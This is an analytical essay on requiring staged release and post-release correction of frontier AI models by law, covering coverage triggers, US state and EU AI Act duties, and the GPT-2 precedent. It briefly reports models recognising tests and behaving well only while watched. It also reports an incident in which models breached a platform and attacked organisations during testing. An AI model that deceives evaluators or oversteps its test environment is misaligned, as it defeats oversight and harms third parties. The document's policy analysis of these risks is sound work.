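# Graduated deployment of frontier AI: requiring staged release and correction by law

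## What staged release is and why some want it required

Graduated deployment is a proposed way of regulating the most capable AI models. Developers would have to release a new model in steps, meet set conditions before each expansion of access, and correct problems found along the way. Both parts of the idea are older than the proposal. AI companies have voluntarily released models in steps since OpenAI did so with the language model GPT-2 in 2019, and makers of medicines, cars and aircraft have long had legal duties to monitor their products and to fix, restrict or recall them. The phrase "graduated deployment corrections framework" describes the combination but is not an established legal term, and no known law requires all of it.

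### Frontier models and what their developers can still change

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task, at or near the highest level of capability that exists at the time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses much the same definition. The earlier *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a highly capable model that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. For staged release, it is easier to define frontier models only by how capable they are relative to other models, because a developer has to know whether the rules apply before anyone knows how dangerous the model is. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty, and some of them preferred to define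 the frontier by new and broad capabilities instead.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. With hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet through a chat page or an API, which lets other companies' software call the model. With open weights, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own hardware. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranks six levels of access from fully closed to fully open and counts gradual or staged access as one of them, but in a graduated framework staging is better understood as movement along that scale.

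A developer has more control after release if it hosts the model than if it publishes the weights. On a hosted model, it can close an account, filter answers, switch off a function or withdraw the model, and the change reaches every user at once. After publishing weights, it can offer a better version and ask people to use it, but it cannot monitor or recall existing copies. Meta tried a compromise in February 2023, when it gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied. According to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted them on several websites within a week, in breach of the terms.

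Developers who release a model's weights can still stage the release if the weights come last. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a sequence in which the developer first offers hosted access, either to trusted partners (organisations chosen to use a model before the public can) or to the public. The developer then observes the model for a period, perhaps does more safety training, and releases the weights if it is confident that they pose minimal systemic risk. Because nobody can reverse the release of weights, the developer needs much more confidence for that step than for adding another thousand hosted users.

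Staged release means giving access to a model or its functions in steps and learning from each step before taking the next. A stage is a period with fixed limits on who may use the model, which functions they get and how much they may use it. A release condition is what the developer must show before the next stage begins. The term "deployment correction" comes from *Deployment Corrections* by O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), who drew on incident response in cybersecurity. It means a change made after release to reduce harm, from blocking one user to withdrawing the model. A deployment correction becomes a corrective obligation when the law requires it within a set time and requires proof that it worked. O'Brien and colleagues limited their proposal to models whose developers keep control of access, because they judged such restrictions largely unenforceable for open models.

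Staged release and correction depend on each other. Stages only delay general release if nobody has the power to make corrections along the way. Without stages, corrections come after general release, when they are hardest to make because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, customers may already depend on the capability that the developer wants to restrict.

### The case for a legal duty

The argument goes back to three problems that Anderljung and 23 colleagues set out in 2023. The group came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

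The unexpected capabilities problem, as they called it, is that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, in training or after release. Users discovered that just asking a language model to reason step by step improved its answers. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. The deployment safety problem is the difficulty of keeping a released model from doing harm when some users try to get round its safeguards and the same text can be advertising or propaganda, depending on the setting. The proliferation problem arises because a frontier model is very expensive to train but cheap to run. Once its weights leak or a rival reproduces it, people beyond any regulator's reach will have its capabilities. These problems make one another worse, because a developer that learns late what its model can do may learn it after the model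 has spread.

From here to a duty to stage takes four steps.

Tests before release miss some harms, for several reasons given by O'Brien and colleagues. Testing methods were new, and models had too many possible uses to test them all. Some dangers arise only outside the laboratory, where a model interacts with other systems and faces determined attackers. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, and some harms take time to appear. The concern about deception looked speculative in 2023, but later evidence supports it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. Companies also build models into scaffolds, software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps.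 *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) concludes that testing a model through its direct interface cannot certify the safety of the whole system.

The more people use a faulty model before it is repaired, the more harm it can do. A hypothetical model is released first to 20 organisations for 1 million sessions over 30 days, then to 2,000 verified organisations for 20 million sessions over 60 days, and then for general access at 400 million sessions a month. If a fault does harm once in 5 million sessions and the developer needs ten days to notice and repair it, those ten days would bring about 27 harmful sessions at general access but fewer than one in the second stage, when daily traffic is a fortieth as large. Staging reduces the harm done before the repair, even though in this example it makes the fault no rarer and the repair no quicker.

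Anderljung and colleagues wrote that developers had learned much of what they knew about their models' limits by releasing them to limited groups of users. They also quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that some abilities are discovered only after a million people have the model. His remark supports learning from use, but it also suggests that releasing a model to a small group could leave some abilities undiscovered.

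Competition gives developers a reason to release models too soon. A developer that holds a model back loses revenue and perhaps customers, while the public gets most of the safety benefit. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies that withdrew a risky model early would fall behind those that did not. Schuett and colleagues list the gap between developers' incentives and the public interest among the assumptions behind their recommendations. Anyone who rejects that assumption will find the case for compulsion much weaker. Amodei (2026) partly rejects it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls the commercial race to the bottom very real, but maintains that a leading company can lead its rivals to improve by example because recruits and customers notice. He still proposes legislation in the same essay. A legal duty would also cover companies that care less about being seen as responsible,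 which are less likely to follow a rival's example.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei discusses the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can seldom foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Together, the steps of a staged release offer a partial way out, because some effects appear while they are still easy to control.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and some means of enforcement, possibly licences, but not stages fixed by statute. Their suggested standards included a lighter repeat of the risk assessment about every three months after release, and the ability to roll a model back at short notice. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch* for the think tank Third Way, comes closer to a graduated framework. He would make vetting mandatory, give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first, keep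 decisions to block or release a model time-bound and reversible where possible, and continue oversight after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes further by having regulators run the access tiers, which earlier work on staged release had left to developers.

### When a stage teaches nothing

The third step, on learning, is the weakest of the four. It holds only if the harm can appear during the stage, among the people admitted to it, and at a level society can bear.

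Staged release is poorly suited to catching slow harms. O'Brien and colleagues mention job losses that leave a critical industry vulnerable, and methods of misuse that people take time to invent. Neither is likely to appear within the 90 days that the hypothetical model spends in its first two stages. A clean record at the end of stage 2 would be some evidence against sudden faults but almost none against slow ones. Longer stages help a little, but no tolerable stage would be long enough for a labour market to adjust. Duties that continue after general access therefore have to address these slower harms.

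Early users may also differ from later ones. The arithmetic above assumed that every session carried the same risk. If the harm comes from fraudsters, and the first 2,000 organisations are verified hospitals, banks and software firms, the expected number of frauds in stage 2 is near zero however many sessions they run, because the developer has chosen users who are unlikely to do what it most needs to observe. *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that wider access reaches more malicious actors. If trusted partners get access first, most of those actors arrive in the last stage. Paid testers who attack the model on purpose can supply some of the missing evidence, but relying on them brings back the limits of testing.

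If a model could guide someone through making a pandemic pathogen, the first misuse to learn from would already be the catastrophe that the framework exists to prevent. Anderljung and colleagues would not deploy a model at all if it posed severe risks that its developer could not reduce with enough confidence. Limited access still does some good in such a case, since fewer people have the chance to misuse the model, but it doesn't test whether wider access is safe, so a stage without incidents is no reason to expand it.

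Staging by release also misses risks that arise before release. Thieves can steal a model's weights before any customer has access, and internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own model, can itself be risky. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. A post by annawang (2026), *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a minimum wait before internal use, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90.

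Staged release also has drawbacks, since every stage delays benefits as well as harms. Anderljung and colleagues worried that rules of this kind could slow innovation, entrench the companies able to comply, let industry capture its regulator and give governments a power they might abuse. The last worry is no longer hypothetical in the United States. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the administration's interventions of June 2026 as a de facto licensing scheme. Sexton sees the same events as a reason to legislate, because the government already has a veto and a statute would at least require evidence and procedure for using it. His argument is persuasive only if the statute binds the officials who apply it.

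### Approval, disclosure or liability instead

The simplest alternative to staged release is a single approval before release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed one version, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers above a threshold of computing power would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme before putting them on the market, with steep daily fines for violators. A check before release protects against catastrophic first misuse better than any stage, because it happens before anyone outside the developer has the model, but it is worse for problems that tests miss, because the decision rests on evidence gathered before real use began. It also needs a capable examiner. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, examined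 a framework with a mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so the requirement would constrain them only as far as the agency's capacity allowed. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. A staged-release law would have the same problem, and would require several decisions instead of one.

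A disclosure law is less demanding for everyone involved than required staged release. The developer publishes its safety procedures and test results and reports serious incidents, but it still decides whether to release the model. According to the New York State Senate's text for one such law, the aim is to give the government and the public timely and accurate information. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic first favoured disclosure because nobody could yet tell what form the risks would take, and rules written too early might have missed them. He now considers disclosure insufficient and wants the government to have the power to block or reverse releases, on the model of aviation. Still, the political record favours disclosure. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the more demanding US state bills had failed while modest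 ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the chief task of regulation for now is to reduce uncertainty. If they are right, disclosure achieves much of this with little burden. However, it cannot produce evidence from limited use if the developer goes straight to general access, and it leaves a company free to publish a worrying result and release the model anyway.

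Liability lets the developer choose its own stages and makes it pay damages if it chose badly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety plans and imposed a duty of reasonable care to prevent critical harms, meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the state's attorney general could have sought damages when a breach of that duty caused such harm. Liability is attractive because no official has to guess how large a stage should be, and the developer, which knows the model best, has a reason to find out. But the threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and paying them does not undo a pandemic. Anderljung and colleagues reserved frontier regulation for harms where remedies after the fact would not be enough.

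Approval, reporting and liability can be combined more easily than their advocates sometimes suggest. A graduated law would require a small approval at each release condition and reporting within each stage, and it could leave liability in place. It adds the chance to change the release decision while few people have the model. That chance is most valuable for harms that are fairly frequent, appear quickly and can be repaired, and least valuable for rare catastrophes.

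### The questions a designer must answer

Anyone drafting such a law has to settle the following points, in roughly this order, because each answer narrows the next.

1. Which models and developers does the duty cover, and does it begin with internal use or with the first outside user?
2. What changes from one stage to the next: the users, the functions, the amount of use, or some mixture?
3. How many users and sessions, over how many days, would reveal the harms that a stage is there to find?
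4. What must the developer show before moving on, who decides, and what happens if the decision is late?
5. Who watches the model during a stage, and which incidents must the developer report, to whom and how fast?
6. When something goes wrong, which correction must follow, within what time, and what counts as proof that it worked?
7. Who bears the cost of delay, who gets the advantage of early access, and how could a developer or user get round the stages?

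## Which models and developers a staging duty would cover

A staging law needs a trigger that a developer can check before anyone outside the company uses the model. This rules out the number of users, one of the measures listed in *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), because an unreleased model has none. Four other measures are worth comparing: the computation used to train the model, the developer's revenue, the model's measured capability, and its relation to a model that the law already covers.

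### Computation and revenue

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that chips perform to train a model. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. The EU AI Act uses a threshold a tenth as high, 10²⁵, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm.

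Legislators like to use compute to decide which models to cover because developers can estimate it before training begins. A developer would then know months ahead that it had to plan a staged release. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that tying scrutiny to dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but these often come to light too late.

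A fixed compute threshold covers more models as the field advances. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the figure of 10²⁶ when no model on the market had reached it, according to Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those will be well behind the leaders, and a duty tied to 10²⁶ alone would put them through trials meant for the newest models. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ raises the same problem sooner. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed that the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reprinted with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold might cover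 hundreds of models within a few years.

A compute threshold can also miss models that get their ability in other ways. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose it spends 3 × 10²⁶ operations on the large model and 2 × 10²⁵ on the small one. The small model may keep much of the large one's ability, but its own training compute falls below the three states' threshold, so the developer could release it to everyone on the first day. New York's act covered distilled models until amendments in March 2026 replaced that provision with California's language. A threshold can also miss reasoning models, because they do much of their computing when they answer a question. And a developer near the threshold can choose how to count its compute, since *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for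 deciding which activities to include.

A revenue threshold, by contrast, selects companies. SB 53 keeps its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million a year in revenue, and the other two states follow it. This threshold exempts universities and small firms, but it still covers a rich company whose model exceeds the compute threshold and is otherwise unremarkable. It misses a well-funded start-up with a leading model and few sales. If the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, such a company could release its model to a hundred million people before the rules applied to it. A developer could also put the model in a subsidiary with little income, so the statute has to count the revenue of affiliated companies together.

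Ball and Ramakrishnan, in their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, favour triggers based on the company over triggers based on the model. Company triggers suit duties that run all year, such as securing weights or supervising internal use, because these duties don't depend on which model crossed a threshold. They suit staging less well, because a stage limits the reach of one new model, and the harm from a faulty model depends on who uses it and how much, regardless of its developer's revenue the previous year.

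### Capability and family resemblance

In the EU, exceeding the compute figure only creates a presumption that a model is covered. The legal test, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, is whether the model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model lacks those capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and can change the figure as training becomes more efficient. On paper, these provisions correct both faults of a compute threshold.

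In practice somebody has to measure the capability, but the Act gives no score at which a capability becomes high-impact. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a specimen document from a group that tests AI models, shows what such a score might look like. One of its danger levels begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A threshold like that will wrongly cover a model that does well on exercises but poorly against real networks, and it will miss abilities that appear only once users connect the model to better tools. It also gives developers a reason to test half-heartedly, with weak prompts or too little computing time, and report a low score. The result may arrive only weeks before the planned release, which is late to learn that the release must be staged.

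Family resemblance is the least familiar of the four, though EU practice already uses it. The Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. Pre-training is the first and usually largest phase of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Under this rule, a developer can't escape its duties by renaming an update. The rule is too broad where the later version is weaker or narrower than the original, and it doesn't cover an outsider who copies a model by training on its answers. A developer could also avoid it by starting a new pre-training run with the same methods.

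Under the family rule, a model that is trained further counts as the same model, so if its abilities jump after it is in general access, the upgrade reaches everyone at once. If the hypothetical model has 400 million sessions a month at that point, a new fault that does harm once in 5 million sessions would cause about 80 harmful sessions in the first month. A staging law should keep the family rule for coverage, but send a model back to an earlier stage when its capabilities rise materially.

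*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) and comments from LawAI, a legal research group, to California's working group on frontier models both recommend using compute as a first filter and a better measure as the second. LawAI also asks that a definition track risk, resist circumvention, be clear and remain flexible. No single trigger here meets all four criteria. A workable combination would require a developer to notify the regulator and run tests if it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or distilled one from such a model. Staged release would be required only if the tests showed that the model matched or beat the best models in general use on some dangerous ability. The regulator could also call in a model that the filter missed, as the Commission can. A small company with low revenue could face less paperwork, but its model should not be exempt.

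Someone also has to keep the thresholds current. Maldonado wants Congress to give that job to CAISI, whereas SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. Developers must also be able to learn what the threshold is, which is a problem under Executive Order 14409 because its threshold is classified. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes the order as the first federal review framework for frontier models.

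### What the laws already require

| Law | In force | Main trigger | Outside check | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations; strictest duties from $500 million revenue | None required | None to approve or stage it |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California | None required | None to approve or stage it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | As in California | Annual independent audit from 2028 | None to approve or stage it |
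| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Commission may evaluate the model | Commission may restrict, withdraw or recall |

The three American laws are disclosure laws. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of its release. It must also report serious incidents, which New York requires too, on a shorter deadline. Because the developer must follow its framework, any promise in it to release a model in steps is enforceable in California. But nothing obliges the developer to make that promise, and it can rewrite the framework later. Illinois's annual audits will show whether companies follow their frameworks, but not whether a particular release was ready to widen. The hypothetical model would pass through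 its first two stages in 90 days, so an audit could easily arrive after general access.

The EU comes much closer. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, and one way to comply is to follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Before placing a model on the market, a signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, and it monitors the model afterwards. It may proceed only while the risks remain acceptable by criteria it set in advance. Otherwise, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risks.

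The same code lists staged access by name among its example safety measures. The examples are admitting only approved users to the API, widening access as monitoring after release produces evidence, or holding back the weights at first. This is close to a definition of staged release, but signatories don't have to adopt it because it is only an example. They may instead use filters, or train the model to refuse dangerous requests, if those measures suffice. They may also choose to make growth in user access a trigger for extra, lighter tests. A developer could therefore sign the code, comply in full and release a new model to the whole public in one day.

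Companies can also decline to sign. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and reports that Meta has not signed. Meta still has to meet the Act's obligations, but those do not mention stages.

### What the Commission can do

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how enforcement can escalate. The office can demand documents, then evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts, and then request changes, up to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

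The procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), give the Commission unusually extensive power to evaluate models. Its access may extend to the weights, the servers that host the model and everything the company's own employees can reach, and it may tell the company to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the examiners. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and it finds, on first examination, that the company has broken the Act.

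A less drastic power might already make staged release compulsory. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, a provider in talks with the AI Office can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. For example, a company could offer to limit a model to 2,000 verified organisations until it had repaired a fault, and the Commission could give that limit legal force. But this works for only one model at a time, depends on the company making an offer, and requires officials with time to negotiate. Christoph calls the unit that oversees these models small and cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

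### Whether the duty starts before release

The Act's first serious enforcement dispute concerns models that their developers were still testing. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, as quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies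 as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble applies this exclusion to product development as well as pure science. Lawyers who doubt that the Commission has authority here argue that the exclusion applies because the companies were testing the models before release.

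The Commission's guidelines support the opposite view, because they start a model's lifecycle at the large pre-training run and call for continuous risk assessment from then on. Bloomberg's sources similarly say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the offence is failing to foresee where the test could lead, rather than running it. But guidelines cannot override the statute, and the exclusion has no exception for badly planned tests.

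The family rule may matter more than either argument. If a tested model came from the same pre-training run as one already on sale, then under the Commission's definition it was already on the market, and an exemption for activity "prior to" market placement would no longer cover it. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya contains a further exception, for testing in real-world conditions. It fits these cases poorly because it is written for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and these models got out by accident.

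Internal use raises a separate question because a model that a company has put to work is no longer only being tested. Apollo Research, which studies deception and loss of control in AI systems, reads Article 2(8) as covering only activity before any deployment, including internal deployment. It admits that the position of general-purpose models is uncertain. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports this reading, since the allowance it describes for models used in purely internal processes does not extend to models with systemic risk.

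A staging law should not leave this to litigation. It could require notice and a risk assessment before substantial internal use, and start the stages with the first outside user. It also has to specify where that user must be located. If all 20 organisations in the hypothetical first stage were American, the model would not yet be on the EU market, and a European regulator might first encounter it in stage 2 or 3. An EU law could require developers to provide the evidence from earlier stages abroad before the model enters the EU market.

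### Whether Congress will displace the state laws

Anything a US state adds to its law may not last, because Congress can preempt state law, meaning displace it with a federal rule. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would do so for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish safety frameworks under federal law and risk penalties of up to $1 million a day. According to a document from Trahan's office, the bill would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, and state attorneys general would keep a role in enforcement.

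Supporters of preemption worry about conflicting rules and one strict state setting policy for the country. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that a restrictive state law can become a de facto national standard and burden interstate commerce. If a California staging law capped a model at 2,000 organisations, for example, a developer would find it hard to run an uncapped version in the other 49 states and might delay the release everywhere.

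Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the draft would turn the present floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling. In August his group accepted narrow preemption, but only if the federal framework met a set of minimum conditions. The disagreement is largely about what states would get in exchange. The draft requires disclosure but not staged release, so a state that wanted staging would lose the power to require it and get no similar federal requirement in return.

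Perhaps it would keep that power, though. The draft displaces state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model but leaves alone those on use or deployment. A limit on how many people may use a finished model looks like a rule about deployment, while a requirement that the developer retrain the model before the next stage looks like a rule about development. A staging statute with both provisions could therefore survive in part. A drafter who wanted it to survive would set conditions on access and let the company choose how to fix the model.

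### What each law would need

California and New York would need to change their laws the most. Their legislatures would have to set limits on users and use for each stage, or tell an agency to set them, and forbid a developer to exceed them until it had met the release conditions. They would also have to give an official the power to refuse wider release, which neither law now does, and require developers to correct problems by a deadline. California could build on the report it already requires for each new model by requiring an updated one each time a developer plans to widen access, early enough for someone to read it first. New York would also have to restore its coverage of distilled models, and California would have to add such coverage.

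Illinois would need the same provisions, but it is expected to have auditors who could serve as inspectors. It could tie their audits to releases instead of fixed dates, with a short audit at the end of each stage. The auditors would supply evidence for the decision, which a public official would still have to make.

For the EU, the main change is to add staged access to Article 55's duties for models with systemic risk, and to limit it to frontier models so that hundreds of older ones don't have to wait for review. Changing the code alone would bind only its signatories. The Commission can already inspect and restrict a model and penalise developers that don't comply, but it would need a duty to decide at each stage within a fixed time, and the staff to do it. The amendment should also state explicitly that Article 2(8) does not excuse a developer from assessing risk before internal use.

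## Choosing the stages

Once drafters have decided which models a law covers, they have to decide what changes from one stage to the next. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, it varied the size of the model. Companies now mostly vary who may use a model and what it will do for them, which gives a regulator more options but also more to specify.

### GPT-2 and its four sizes

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a passage of text in fairly coherent prose. OpenAI trained four versions with different numbers of parameters (weights). On 14 February 2019 it described all four but released only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the other three over the next nine months.

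| Date | Parameters | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August 2019 | 774 million | A first report and a model agreement for research partners |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detector |

Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with OpenAI staff, traces the decision to employees trying out the model. One senior member generated fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and the samples alarmed colleagues. Staff also wanted to change publication habits before the stakes rose, and they expected Google to publish something similar without any precautions. OpenAI adopted the name "staged release" only in May.

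Between releases, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and worked with four research institutions, which could study versions the public did not have. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the partners' agreement, which required them to report every four weeks and to submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher.

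The partners produced much of the useful evidence. A Cornell team asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, and said such results made it more cautious. By November the team had credibility scores out of 10 for three model sizes: 6.07 for the 355 million parameter version, 6.72 for the 774 million parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. OpenAI did not say in either announcement what score would have stopped the release, so it could use evidence that people believed the text to support caution in August and publication in November.

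The Middlebury Institute, another OpenAI partner, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further) on their own texts to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too little to rely on alone. OpenAI also monitored forums and found people discussing spam and phishing, but nobody writing code for either. This is weak evidence of safety because, as Solaiman and colleagues conceded, states and other skilled groups are hard to observe, and anyone who had downloaded the weights could run the model privately, leaving OpenAI no logs to check.

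Many researchers thought delaying GPT-2's release was pointless. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the first reaction of academics who study language processing as largely negative, with some saying the model was nothing special. VentureBeat reported that Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, argued that withholding the model hurt students and researchers with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious groups from building their own.

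The critics were largely right about copying. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the weights of a full-size copy while OpenAI was still withholding its own, and pointed out that the strategy relied on such models being hard to replicate. Cohen also told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding slowed work on countermeasures, because large models were the best tools for spotting text they had generated. In the same article Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, saw little use in staging the release of a model so easily copied, but thought it might set a useful precedent. By November others had released larger language models, but OpenAI still completed the last stage to give the field a full test case.

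Delaying GPT-2's release probably did little to prevent its misuse. A delay protects people only until someone else releases an equivalent model, and in 2019 many groups could afford to train one. A frontier model costs far more to reproduce, so its developer can expect a longer head start, though how long depends on its rivals.

### From smaller models to fewer users

OpenAI varied GPT-2's size because it was releasing the weights, so its only real choice was which version to release. Solaiman, first author on the GPT-2 report, set out the alternatives in 2023 as a gradient of release. It runs from closed systems through hosted access and APIs to downloadable weights, and ends with a fully open release, which adds the training data and code. Even if an API allows fine-tuning, the developer can still track users and limit their rate of use. Each step towards openness makes the system easier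 for outsiders to study and harder for the developer to control.

OpenAI first offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only through an API. A company that hosts its model this way can give the full version to a few people first, so the meaning of "staged release" changed. *Staged release*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the term has become vaguer since GPT-2. For a hosted model, it might mean starting with a weaker version, with a small number of users, or without functions such as fine-tuning.

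According to the post, staging probably mattered little, because new models seldom advanced the frontier far and a company that tested thoroughly and watched for misuse would gain little from it. But the post also predicted that staging would become more important once fairly small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. That prediction now looks relevant to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as the company's first model at its "Critical" level. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

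A smaller version of a model makes a poor first stage if the dangerous ability appears only in the large version, because releasing the small one reveals nothing about that ability. Giving the full model to a few people is usually more informative.

### What a stage can limit

Besides being limited in size, a stage can restrict who uses the model, how much they use it, and which functions they get. It can also restrict the model's tools and autonomy, fine-tuning, and access to the weights.

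Limits on the number of users and the volume of use are the easiest to write into law, because a developer can count accounts and sessions. They reduce harm that grows with use but do much less against harm that needs only one determined user and one session, where the identity of the users matters more than their number.

Limits on functions stop a model from helping with certain work, such as breaking into computers. But a security team testing its own network sends much the same requests as an attacker, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers also blocks the team. Companies have responded by checking who the user is before relaxing the filter.

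Tools and autonomy cover what the model may do without a person's approval, such as browsing the web, running code, sending messages, or working for hours on one task. The LessWrong post favours withholding powerful scaffolding at first. Commenters noted that users normally build their own scaffolding, but that a company could prevent some of this by offering access only through its own interface or through an API with rate limits and monitoring. Fine-tuning needs separate treatment because it lets a customer change the model's behaviour after the developer has tested it, as Middlebury's experiment showed.

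A release stage can test only the functions available to its users. If the hypothetical model gained web browsing only at general access, browsing would go straight into 400 million sessions a month. Each risky function therefore needs its own period with few users, before or during the wider stages.

Developers should also avoid changing everything at once. Suppose the developer admits 1,980 more organisations, connects the model to the web and allows fine-tuning on the same day, and the rate of incidents then triples. The developer would struggle to tell whether to remove the new users, web access or the fine-tuned copies. Adding users first and functions a few weeks later makes the cause easier to find.

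### How companies limit access now

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 is the best-known recent case of restricting users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to repair them before attackers had a similar tool. Because the aim was to get flaws fixed rather than to learn about the model, it was justified in choosing partners for what they could fix.

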